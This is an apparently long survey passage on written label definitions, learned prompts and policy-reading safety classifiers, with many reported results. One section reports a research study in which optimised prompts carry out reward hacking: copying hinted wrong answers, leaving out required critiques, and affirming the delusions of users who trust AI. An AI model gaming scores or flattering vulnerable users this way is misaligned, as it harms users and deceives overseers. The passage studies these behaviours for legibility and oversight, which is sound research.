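Azizi and colleagues propose a simple check for users who cannot see a model's code. The user sends the same question twice, with the same definitions but different option names, and compares the probabilities to see whether the names affect the decision. If the probabilities are identical, the names have no effect, and the definitions must be complete enough to stand alone. The check needs no labelled examples.

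One pair of calls covers only one input, so it makes sense to repeat the check on a sample of real inputs. Some models also return different labels for identical requests. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent 6,324 requests to Jev twice, 173 labels (2.7%) changed. Measuring this variation first lets a user check whether changing the names causes a clearly larger change. A model can also pass by ignoring the input. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer to every PolicyBench ticket when the names were swapped, which is consistent but useless. Testing a few tickets with obvious answers would reveal this.

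The same comparison can identify doubtful decisions. For laya-typed-decisions, the answers with meaningful and neutral names disagreed on 19% of PolicyBench tickets, and the answer with meaningful names was wrong on 90% of those. Setting them aside raised accuracy on the rest from 74.2% to 89.2%. Using neutral names for all the tickets gave almost the same accuracy without excluding any, so the comparison is mainly useful when the names have to keep their meaning. Adding an instruction to ignore the names raised accuracy by only 1.4 points.

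### Confidence scores miss these errors

Accepting a model's confident answers and sending the rest for review works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence. A common measure of this is *AUROC*, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

On the classification tasks with normal names, the confidence of laya-typed-decisions separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81. When each definition appeared under another class's name, the AUROC fell to 0.24, so wrong answers usually had higher confidence than correct ones. A system that accepted the confident answers would have accepted mostly errors and sent the correct answers for review. VON's AUROC was 0.81 in both cases, as expected, because it never receives the class names.

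Less extreme conflicts can also go unnoticed. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested how models detect toxic comments when given definitions borrowed from other datasets. Some definitions covered only attacks on a person's identity, while others included any disruptive behaviour in an online game. The borrowed definitions changed the predictions but did not lower the models' reported confidence. The models had no information showing that the definition was wrong for the dataset, so a developer cannot rely on confidence to detect an outdated policy in a prompt.

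Missing definitions cause similar problems. Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash each question about the invented vocabulary ten more times, and it repeated 41% of its original errors in all ten answers. Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 on these questions without definitions and 0.82 when each question included a short explanation of the term.

### Sensitivity to wording and order

Changes to the wording or layout that leave the rule intact can also alter the model's answers. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on a codebook for political events. Reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed 21.2% of the predictions on 312 examples. Average accuracy rose just from 0.619 to 0.625, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the changed predictions.

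Negation caused a more serious failure in typed decision models. Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions, which should reverse the answer, but the three LAYA checkpoints and VON returned nearly the same probability as before on almost every question. The accuracy of laya-typed-decisions fell from 64% to 36%, and warning the model to pay attention to the negation did not help. VON had the same problem although it ignores option names, so passing the two-call test does not show that a model interprets the rest of the question correctly. Asking "Is the request authorised?" is safer than asking "Is it false that the request is authorised?"

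Irrelevant information in a request can also influence the model's decision. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, collected 702,000 judgments of jokes, summaries and helpful replies from Jev, Cloudflare's Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider. In one experiment, a note beside each text claimed that 80% or 20% of previous readers preferred it, and the instructions told the model to judge only the text. Swapping the two claims changed Perplexity Decider's choice of the funnier text in 40.4% of pairs. Repeating identical requests changed its choice in at most 0.08% of pairs, so random variation explains little of the effect.

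Order and neutral names had smaller effects in the same study. Jev gave a summary about 6 points more probability when it came second. Clef Flash favoured the text named A by 8.6 points when judging humour and the one named B by 8.2 points when judging summaries. These were subjective comparisons, where a small bias can decide a close case, and rules with clear answers may be more stable. Still, because even the names A and B can affect the result, averaging over both assignments would be sensible for close decisions.

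### Evidence that written rules do change decisions

Definitions clearly improve accuracy in normal use, although the swapped-label results might suggest that they hardly matter. In He and colleagues' tests, the average F1 across the four models was 0.457 with label names alone, 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with a fuller codebook that added examples and rules for difficult cases. The codebook makes distinctions that its label names do not. For example, it counts announcing a hunger strike as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it as yielding.

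Results with neutral labels are further evidence that the models use the written definitions. With names such as LABEL_1 and the fuller codebook, the average F1 was 0.519, compared with 0.152 for prompts that had labelled examples but no definitions. When He and colleagues swapped the real names, the average fell to 0.081. They warn that the last figure is hard to interpret because parts of the prompt still used the old names, so the models received contradictory instructions as well as unfamiliar labels.

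Even a definition that agrees with the labels can leave errors uncorrected. Casanova and colleagues gave nine models only the name of a toxicity task, then added definitions, examples or automatically optimised prompts. These additions corrected 34.8% of the original errors, and errors made with high confidence were the hardest to correct. Models whose own explanation of toxicity resembled the dataset's definition tended to be more accurate, so it may help to ask a model what it understands by a term before choosing it for a task.

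Šuppa and Kopčan directly measured the effect of individual sentences. Their search for better questions, described in the previous section, had produced 65 that state an annotation convention. Adding these to the original questions raised the score by 2.5 points on average (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). The versions with and without the sentences both had calibrated probabilities, so the sentences did more than correct how often the model chose each class.

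Deleting the same sentences from the optimised questions lowered the score by 1.3 points. This drop was not statistically significant, and deleting the same amount of other text had a similar effect. The drop may have been small because the rest of the classifier could supply part of what a deleted sentence stated. Either way, it is small compared with the 14.4 points that the full optimised questions added, so most of the improvement did not come from stating conventions in words.

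The average may hide large effects on particular datasets. For example, the TREC rule about companies corrected many answers even though it contradicts the ordinary meaning of its label.

### What swapped labels say about ordinary use

A swapped-label test shows whether a model will apply a label in a new sense when the prompt redefines it. A poor result is a good reason to avoid familiar names for unusual rules, and to check a fine-tuned classifier carefully after a change of policy. It is much weaker evidence about how the model handles ordinary definitions, which usually narrow or extend a label's meaning without replacing it. A model might fail to label riots as "march" when told to, and still correctly apply a rule about which marches count. Mishra and colleagues make the same point about their own test, which moves whole definitions between labels without changing the boundary of any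 category.

A definition that contradicts a label's usual meaning can also look like a mistake. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one sentence follows from another. In one condition, they defined "contradiction" as a case where the second sentence must be true if the first is, and GPT-4 declined to answer. That counts as a failure to follow the definition, but a careful human coder might also have stopped to ask whether the labels had been swapped.

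Mohammadi and colleagues also tested a subtler change in the same study, closer to an edit someone might make to a policy. They redefined "entailment" so that the second sentence only had to be possibly true, not necessarily true. GPT-4's agreement with the original labels stayed at 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It apparently kept to the usual meaning of a well-known term, although the score alone does not show whether individual answers changed.

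Developers can test their own rules this way by editing one clause without changing the label. If "and" becomes "or" in the ticket rule, tickets that meet exactly one condition should move from "hold" to "escalate", and the rest should not change. The rule determines the right answers, so developers don't need labelled data, and a few dozen invented tickets are enough for a first check. The model is not applying the edit if tickets that should move stay at "hold", and the edit has had unintended effects if any other tickets change.

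## What can be read from learned text and from trained weights

Editing a definition and checking whether the answers change shows whether a model applies it, but each clause needs its own test. Much of the appeal of text parameters is the hope that people can read the classifier instead of running these tests. To do that, a person must be able to read the parameters and predict the classifier's decisions from them. The parameters must also contain everything the classifier learned in training, or some of its decisions will still be unexpected.

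Text can meet one of these conditions and fail another. The decision tree from the two-blob run was legible but not faithful, because the learner often did not follow it. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" is legible and nothing in it is wrong, but the frozen model supplies most of the rule.

### Prompts that describe how to exploit a score

The most direct evidence of what can be read from learned text comes from tasks other than classification. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) built three tasks with deliberately flawed scores and checked whether prompts optimised for those scores described the flaws. *Reward hacking* means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in it, without doing the task as intended. The prompts were optimised with GEPA, using one of three frontier models to write them and a frozen Qwen3-30B-A3B to carry them out. For comparison,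 Biddulph and Carroll used reinforcement learning to train LoRAs for the same model on the same scores.

| Task | What the model should do | What the flawed score rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions | Choosing the wrong answer suggested by a hint, which half the questions contain |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to a user who asks whether a delusional idea is true | Agreeing with users whose past chats show that they trust AI, and replying sensibly to the others |
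| Word Chain | Connect two words through common phrases, then list reasons why the links might be invalid | Leaving out the reasons, because the model that grades the chain also reads them |

An earlier post about the study, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, includes a learned prompt from the sycophancy task. It tells the model to use its memory of past chats to sort the user into one of two types. "The Skeptic" consults professionals and checks facts, and the model should tell this user that their suspicion is a delusion or a reaction to stress. "The Believer" acts on advice without review, and the model should tell this user that their suspicion is true. A reader can see what is wrong with these instructions. The prompt also contains a small classifier of users, although the task is to write a reply.

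For each response that exploited the flaw, Biddulph and Carroll had GPT-5 check whether the prompt stated the strategy. For models trained by reinforcement learning, GPT-5 instead checked the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. Among models that exploited the flaw often, the prompts stated the strategy more consistently than the written reasoning did in all three tasks. The difference among these models was largest in Word Chain, where the prompts stated the strategy in 93% of cases and the written reasoning did in 1%.

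The 93% figure comes from runs in which the optimiser's instructions asked for reward-hacking strategies, because the frontier models seemed reluctant to propose them. Without that request, only one Word Chain run hacked more than 60% of the time, and its prompts stated the strategy in 32% of cases. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning. They do not expect prompts to reveal more than written reasoning does when an exploit requires planning, as many exploits in programming tasks do.

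Prompts were also easier to judge. When Claude Opus 5 repeated the check on a sample, it disagreed with GPT-5 on 4.2% of prompts and 18.0% of reasoning texts. A prompt usually states the strategy as an instruction, while a reasoning text can leave it unclear. In one reasoning text, the model noted that the user believed the answer was A and eventually answered A, but never gave the user's belief as its reason.

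However, a clear instruction doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. Biddulph and Carroll found 56 Hinted MMLU prompts under which the model hacked at most 20% of the time, and 30 of them included an instruction to hack. In most of these 30, the instruction was to repeat an answer the model had given earlier, which conflicted with a sentence in the user's message instructing the model not to anchor on that answer. In one test, deleting the user's sentence raised the average score from 0.69 to 0.87. Someone who read only the optimised prompt would have expected far more hacking than took place. Similarly, someone who read a reassigned definition would expect the model to apply it, even if the model adheres poorly to definitions.

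### Deleting the unwanted passages

A person who finds an exploit in a prompt can delete it, which is not possible with a matrix of weights. Biddulph and Carroll described the exploit to Gemini 3 Pro and had it delete the exploit from the prompt. Hacking generally became less common, and performance on the intended task improved. In Word Chain, the hacking rate fell from 47% to 25%, and a score for the intended behaviour rose from 0.39 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

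They also tried telling Gemini only to remove any strategy that exploits a flaw in the scoring. This worked about as well in the other two tasks, but in Word Chain the hacking rate stayed at 43%. Gemini left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it lacked the information that every user had asked for a critique. The instruction is clear, but only someone who knows the task can tell that it is harmful. A reviewer of a learned moderation rule would likewise need to know the policy the rule is meant to implement.

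### What a learned prompt leaves out

In two of the three tasks, no prompt scored as well as the model trained by reinforcement learning, although that training needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model. Biddulph and Carroll tried to narrow the gap by using the trained model as a teacher. For each training example, GEPA's optimiser also received the teacher's response and its score. This raised the final score in Word Chain by 0.18. The effects in the other tasks were not statistically significant, but the sycophancy comparison had only nine runs per condition, so it could easily have missed a real gain. Adding the teacher's written reasoning never significantly improved the result.

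When a trained model serves as the teacher, the prompt becomes a readable summary of what that model learned in its weights. Some readers of the study asked how much of the trained model's behaviour the summary leaves out. They proposed comparing the internal activity of the trained model and the prompted model on the same inputs, then analysing the difference with interpretability tools. They also suggested repeating the optimisation with different random seeds to see whether the prompts agree. The published experiments include neither check. A gap in scores shows that the summary is missing something, but equal scores would not prove it complete, because two models can earn the same score in different ways.

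A learned prompt can also omit behaviour that the frozen model already has, because the text mostly records how the model's default behaviour had to change. In an early version of Word Chain, the model rarely criticised its own answers whatever the prompt said. An instruction to avoid criticism would have changed little, so the prompts didn't mention the main exploit. Similarly, if a frozen classifier already escalates angry tickets and the training labels happen to agree, a search may not add a sentence about anger because it would do little to improve accuracy.

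### Unreadable prompts that work

Older research shows that a prompt can be effective without being readable at all. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, studied soft prompts, the learned vectors described in the theory section. A simple way to interpret a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the word whose own vector is most similar. To test whether the resulting text means anything, they trained soft prompts to classify well while staying close to an unrelated text of their choice:

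loss = classification loss + γ × distance from the chosen text

The constant γ sets how much closeness matters. The experiments used GPT-2 Large as the frozen model, five classification datasets, and 62 texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. On a film-review dataset, the soft prompts translated almost word for word into the chosen texts, and accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%. The relative loss of accuracy averaged about 1.4% across the five datasets. A prompt that classifies reviews could therefore read as instructions for writing questions.

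These experiments concern a bad translation of numbers into words. A text parameter needs no translation, because the frozen model receives the words themselves, but the words can still be nonsense. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a small network that writes prompts of two or five tokens. With 16 labelled examples per class, the five-token prompts classified more accurately than handwritten ones on every dataset in the main comparison. The learned prompts were often ungrammatical gibberish, yet they still worked well with other language models. The paper's comparison of methods nevertheless marks RLPrompt as interpretable, which seems to mean only that its prompts consist of ordinary tokens.

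Melamed and McCabe (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found unintelligible substitutes for many ordinary prompts. For several models, "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" is more likely than a normal question about star formation to produce an explanation of it. These substitutes also transfer between models, so a prompt's success on several models does not show that it works through its ordinary meaning.

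Later work partly explained such prompts. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analysed 208 machine-made prompts of ten tokens, each of which makes the model Pythia-6.9B write a particular continuation. They could delete at least one token from 73% of the prompts without changing the continuation. Most of the remaining tokens had at least one substitute that worked equally well. The last token was the hardest to replace and often led naturally into the continuation. Some earlier tokens were keywords loosely related to the continuation.

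The researchers also marked which tokens looked important to them. Those tokens had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the others, so the researchers' judgement was better than guesswork. But they could see the continuation while marking the tokens, and explaining a prompt after seeing what it produces is much easier than predicting the result from the prompt.

### What fluent wording fixes

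Most recent prompt optimisers avoid gibberish because a language model writes the candidate prompts. A penalty for improbable text, like the one in the PAC-Bayes bound, has a similar effect. Biddulph and Carroll never saw GEPA produce a completely unintelligible prompt. Fluency makes a prompt readable, but a fluent prompt can still affect a model in ways that its meaning does not suggest.

Some of the sycophancy that remained after deletion came from a style instruction to use jargon such as "Neurological", "Quantum" and "RFID". The instruction doesn't mention agreeing with anyone, but it led the model to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. In Hinted MMLU, calling the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the answer from a fake script more often. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice that such lines look unusual or unnecessary.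 That may be true, but the reader would still have to run the model with and without the line to find out what it does.

Fluent prompts also accumulate sentences that do almost nothing. To find them, Biddulph and Carroll had a language model divide each prompt into pieces and propose sets of pieces to delete, then scored the shortened versions. In every task, they could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the original score, and the shortened prompts still stated the exploit. Someone reviewing a full prompt could therefore spend more than half their time on text that barely affects its score.

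### Whether people can predict the decisions

Researchers can test whether an explanation is useful by asking people to predict a model's answers from it, which they call *simulatability*. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced a version in which a person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers how the model will answer a related question. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model says that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim, so a reader expects it to say that starfish swim too. If it says that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

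Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test with people on 50 yes/no questions, each with seven altered versions. The participants predicted the model's answers more accurately when they saw its explanations. The explanations also improved predictions by language models acting as judges, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Without explanations, the stronger judge predicted better than the weaker one. The benefit depended considerably on how the researchers altered the questions.

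People can also predict well without understanding the rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw heatmaps marking which parts of the data influenced an AI's decisions. Of those who predicted at least 80% of its decisions correctly, only about half could name the pattern the AI used. The rest described something else or nothing. Predicting well is therefore weak evidence that a person has learned the rule, especially if the test cases resemble the ones they practised on.

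The choice of test cases also matters because people can predict most of an accurate classifier's outputs by classifying the texts themselves. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) asked people to predict a text classifier's output on beer reviews and news articles. The researchers chose texts on which every method they compared was 80% to 90% accurate. Anyone who classified those texts perfectly would have predicted 80% to 90% of the outputs without an explanation. The study reduces this problem by having people classify the texts first, but the most informative cases are still those that the classifier gets wrong.

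Using language models in place of people is cheaper but has the same weakness. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can predict another model's answer without relying on the explanation. A strong model may solve the problem itself.

None of these studies tests a learned text parameter. In Hong and Roth's experiment, the explanation accompanies one answer and doesn't affect the next, whereas a text parameter is an input to every decision. A direct test could use the TREC prompt with the rule about companies. One group would read the prompt, another would see only the six label names, and both would predict how the classifier sorts new questions. The difference in their accuracy would show how much the text helps. The closest existing evidence is Ludan and colleagues' finding that people and GPT-4 often answered the same learned questions about fake news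 differently, which suggests that prediction would be difficult on some tasks.

### Reading a rule out of trained weights

The opposite approach is to train a conventional classifier and then look for a readable rule inside it. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, did this with small language models fine-tuned for tasks such as detecting spam, toxicity and sarcasm. Their method works in four steps:

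1. As the classifier processes a text, the program takes the internal values at each token in several layers and converts them into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. It keeps the words with the highest scores.
2. It removes words from the prompt template and the names of the classes.
3. It ranks each remaining word by how much more often it appears when the classifier chooses one class than when it chooses the other.
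4. It keeps the top words as yes/no variables and fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's decisions, not the correct labels.

The table shows how often the resulting rules agree with the classifier on new texts. For comparison, Gao and colleagues fitted rules of the same size to words that appear in the input.

| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Agreement, 16 literal words | Agreement, 16 internal variables |
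|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 98.0% | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Formality | 94.8% | 78.7% | 95.3% |
| Toxicity | 85.5% | 61.0% | 90.5% |
| IMDB film reviews | 94.5% | 69.8% | 89.5% |
| Sentiment | 90.5% | 62.3% | 84.3% |
| Sarcasm | 88.8% | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Average | 92.0% | 71.7% | 88.8% |

A single internal variable reproduced 76.7% of the decisions on average, whereas always predicting the classifier's more common answer would reproduce about 54%.

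Each variable is named with a word that labels a pattern of internal activity, and the name is easy to misread as meaning that the word appears in the review. On average, only 9.8% of activations occur where the named word is in the text. In the sentence "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", for example, the variable "amazing" is active at the word "soooo". The rule still gives the right answer because the variables "bad" and "worse" outweigh it.

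The variables have some connection to the classifier's behaviour. Gao and colleagues took the variable that contributed most to each decision and deleted the words where it was active. The classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted more often than when they deleted the same number of random words, by 12 percentage points. In one toxic comment, the variable "hate" was active at "dark" and "shameless", and deleting those two words changed the classifier's decision. Such deletions can affect several variables at once, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of any one variable.

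### What the missing 11.2% means

The 16-variable rules agree with the classifiers on 88.8% of texts. Much of this agreement is on texts that both get right, so the rules explain less than 88.8% of what the classifiers learned. The rules match the correct labels about 86% of the time, and the classifiers about 92%. If their errors on each task were unrelated, they would still agree on about 81% of texts. The actual agreement is higher, so the rules capture something specific to the classifiers.

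The classifiers' mistakes are a stricter test, because a rule that only described how to do the task correctly would not reproduce them. On the 281 texts the classifiers got wrong, the internal variables led to the same wrong answer 66.2% of the time, compared with 50.9% for literal words. An auditor who read the rule to find out where the classifier fails would therefore miss about a third of the mistakes.

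Part of the remainder probably comes from the form of the rule. Each variable records only whether a word appears, not how strongly, and a weighted sum cannot represent every combination of cues. Sarcasm, which often depends on a contrast between what someone says and what they mean, has the largest remainder. The method of reading the internal values also matters. On four of the tasks, replacing the vocabulary words with features from a separately trained network raised average agreement from 89.9% to 91.7%, but those features have no names. A simpler conversion into words reached 90.8%, but only 24 of its 64 variables were complete English words, compared with 63 for J-Miner's usual method.

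Training a model to agree more often with a classifier can make its stated reasons less faithful. Gao and colleagues trained a much smaller model to predict the 16 variables directly from the text, so that the rule could run without the original classifier. This model agreed with the classifier 91.1% of the time. When they also trained it to imitate the classifier's final decisions, agreement rose to 93.3%, but its predictions of the variables became less accurate. It had learned to mark variables as active when doing so led to the classifier's decision, even if they weren't active in the original classifier.

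Gao and colleagues describe their rules as approximations specific to one trained version of a model. Unlike editing a text parameter, editing an extracted rule never changes what the original classifier does. A developer could deploy an edited rule with the small model, but that would be a new classifier.

### Rules written as code

A language model can also write the classifier as a program. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, call their method CLIPPER. A language model receives a sample of labelled examples and writes one rule in Python that picks out members of a class. The program scores the rule on all the training data, gives it a weight, and draws the next sample mainly from examples that the existing rules handle badly. If p is the share of the training weight on correctly selected examples and q the share on wrongly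 selected ones, the rule's weight is approximately

α = ½ ln(p / q)

For example, a rule with p = 0.20 and q = 0.05 gets a weight of 0.69. The program then halves the importance of the examples that the rule selected correctly, doubles that of the ones it selected wrongly, and rescales the importance of all the examples. The finished classifier doesn't need a language model to make decisions. It adds a constant to the total weight of the rules that match an input and picks the class if the result is positive.

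The code therefore contains the whole classifier, and its meaning does not depend on how a model reads it. As with the regular expressions described earlier, every user gets the same answer, and a reader can predict the mistakes. A rule that searches for "refund" would always wrongly select "your refund page is broken", and a programmer who edits the rule knows exactly which texts the new version will match. The frozen model, given a sentence such as "asks for a refund", would probably avoid this mistake, but nobody could be certain without testing it.

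On five spam and sentiment tasks, CLIPPER had an error rate of 16.4% with 750 training examples when its rules could test only for the presence of words. A conventional rule learner with the same restriction had an error rate of 26.0%. On five kinds of banking query, CLIPPER's error rate was 8.0% with 200 examples. RuleChef, another system in which a language model writes the rules, had error rates between 34.9% and 39.7% with 100 or more examples.

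Kumar and colleagues mainly compare CLIPPER with other methods that learn readable rules, so it is unclear how much less accurate the code is than a fine-tuned model. Rafe and Das's DeBERTa encoder had an error rate of 5.0% on the harder task of separating all 77 kinds of banking query, but they trained it on the full training set.

CLIPPER's rules are also short enough to inspect. On data in tables, such as census records and credit applications, the median classifier had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the settings and the amount of data. The language model's general knowledge helped it write these rules. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of columns and categories with meaningless codes, the average error rate rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. A reader can still check every condition in the finished rules without knowing anything about the model.

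Investigators have used this kind of classifier to avoid relying on a language model's judgement. Kumar and colleagues cite an August 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR's researchers worked with AI agents to design simple text patterns for classifying messages. The agents could have classified the messages directly, but the researchers found that the agents tended to describe other agents' reasoning and deceptive behaviour too charitably.

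## Written policies in deployed moderation and decision services

Online moderation usually needs something more flexible than exact text patterns, because its rules depend on meaning and platforms revise them often. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video game forum that wants to find posts discussing cheating. Suppose the forum later decides that players may report cheaters in public. With a conventional classifier, the forum would have to relabel the affected examples and retrain the classifier. With a language model that applies a written policy, a moderator can add "Posts that only report another player for cheating are allowed" to the policy, and the model receives the new rule with the next post.

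A conventional safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without receiving the policy the labellers followed, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. OpenAI reports that supplying the policy directly works especially well when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or when a platform has too few examples to train one. The platform also has to value a good, explained decision over speed.

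Policies written as prompts are easy to share. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of these for the safety of teenage users. Developers can use a policy unchanged or edit a sentence to suit their service.

### How a policy-reading classifier works

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights. The model receives a policy and the content to classify, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a decision. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, developers can supply their own categories, definitions and thresholds.

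The model's written reasoning can help a developer find an ambiguous sentence in the policy. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning may include language that does not reflect the policy the model received. A convincing explanation can cite a rule the developer never wrote.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator, from August 2026, is much smaller, with 4 billion weights, and also accepts an image. A program assembles its input from the custom policy, the user's message, the assistant's reply if there is one, and instructions about the output format, in that order (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*). A switch at the end of the input determines whether the model writes its reasoning or immediately returns "safe" or "unsafe", with an optional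 list of violated categories. If the developer supplies no policy, the program inserts a default list of harms.

### Accuracy, speed and cost

OpenAI based the open models on its internal tool, Safety Reasoner. It tested the models by giving them several policies at once, and counted an answer as correct only if the model classified the content correctly under every policy. The table also gives F1 scores on two public datasets.

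| Model | Correct under all policies (%) | F1, OpenAI moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (before policy training) | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b (before policy training) | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

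The 46.3% is the share of tests in which the larger model got every policy right, so its accuracy on a single policy could be much higher. If each test had five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies. It also does not say whether the models had already trained on them, which weakens the result as evidence about new policies.

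On the public datasets, policy training raised F1 by 2.5 to 4.2 points. For ToxicChat, a dataset of users' messages to a chatbot, OpenAI adapted a short prompt from its own policies. Some apparent errors may therefore come from differences between those policies and the conventions ToxicChat's annotators followed.

Nemotron 3.5 had an average F1 of 0.85 on two collections of custom policies, DynaGuardrail and CoSA, neither of which is among its listed training sources. The best competing model, Granite Guardian 3.3, scored 0.83. Singh and colleagues give no margin of error for this small lead. Nemotron's F1 on individual policies ranged from 0.72 in a scenario about games to 1.00 in one about language learning.

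Written reasoning did not change Nemotron's average score, but it raised its score in the games scenario to 0.83 and lowered its score in a film scenario from 0.86 to 0.73. A developer would have to test their policy with and without written reasoning.

Both developers also report results that favour other classifiers. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. On standard text-safety benchmarks, the text-only classifier Qwen3Guard scored 0.89 on users' messages and 0.86 on assistants' replies, compared with 0.85 and 0.83 for Nemotron.

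The two policy-reading models suit different workloads. Nemotron takes about 33 milliseconds to check a text against a custom policy when it runs without written reasoning on one H100 GPU, handling one request at a time. OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard takes too much time and computing power to run easily on all of a platform's content. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select relevant content, and Safety Reasoner examines only that content.

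### Training a model to apply policies

Platforms use these models without changing their weights, but the developers first trained them to apply policies. OpenAI began training Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching human experts' policy judgements. NVIDIA used LoRA to fine-tune Google's Gemma 3 4B on data that included pairs of policies and verdicts from fields such as healthcare, finance and education.

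Developers therefore train the weights of one model that interprets written policies, instead of training a separate classifier for each policy. After one round of training, the model can then apply many policies. A platform can add a new rule without labelled examples, though the developer needed a great many of them to build the model.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, show in detail how such training can work. They combined safety datasets that used 19 different sets of categories, with 167 policies in total, including workplace rules from 11 technology companies. The training has three stages:

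1. For each example, a program builds a prompt with a random selection of policies from the relevant set. If the example breaks a policy, that policy is always in the selection. Some prompts also offer "others" as a category.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives a small sample of the examples with their correct answers and explains how each policy applies. After filtering, 1,383 of these explanations serve as fine-tuning data, which teaches the model to reason in the required format.
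3. The model trains further by reinforcement learning with GRPO.

The reward in the last stage is

R = F × (α₁S + α₂C), with α₁ + α₂ = 1

S is 1 if the safe/unsafe verdict is right, and C is 1 if the category is right. F is 1 for a well-formatted answer, 0.5 for one that continues too long after the reasoning, and 0 otherwise. If α₁ and α₂ were both 0.5, a well-formatted answer with the right verdict but the wrong category would earn 0.5.

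Li and colleagues then tested the models on four datasets whose policies were not in the training data. One comparison model, RSafe, was trained on the same examples but with a fixed list of policies in every prompt. Another was trained with GSPR's varied prompts but received no reward for naming the right category. The figures are average accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: verdict | Qwen2.5-7B: category | Qwen3-8B: verdict | Qwen3-8B: category |
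|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 54.5 | 92.7 | 76.5 |
| Fixed policies (RSafe) | 91.6 | 25.2 | 91.8 | 18.5 |
| Varied policies, no category reward | 92.8 | 74.1 | 93.0 | 72.2 |
| Full GSPR | 92.8 | 79.7 | 93.1 | 79.9 |

Training with fixed policies severely reduced both models' ability to pick the right category from a new list. Similarly, in the earlier result, fine-tuned models often kept to the original labels after the definitions were reassigned. But the varied prompts also explicitly asked for a category, so the variation may not explain the whole difference.

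The newer Qwen3 model gained only 0.4 points on verdicts and 3.4 on categories from the full training, because it was already fairly good at both. On the same datasets, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 89.0% on verdicts and 71.2% on categories, lower than Qwen3-8B scored without any policy training. So training a model to apply policies doesn't guarantee that it will do better than a good general-purpose model.

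High verdict scores are also easier to get than they look. One of the four datasets, HEx-PHI, contains only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on it. No model named the right category for more than 58.3% of the HEx-PHI requests. The test policies were new to the models, but their subjects were probably familiar, since many safety policies cover harms such as hate speech. A policy that permits something most others forbid would be a harder test.

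### Written rules as a source of training data

Another design uses written rules to create training examples for a conventional classifier. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that screens conversations with the company's Claude models. It starts with a *constitution*, a list of the kinds of content to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and the kinds to block, such as recipes for mustard gas.

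Claude writes many example requests and replies for each kind of content, and a program then varies their language and style. The results are used to train two classifiers, one for users' messages and one for Claude's replies. The training data also include harmless queries written by a contractor, to reduce false alarms.

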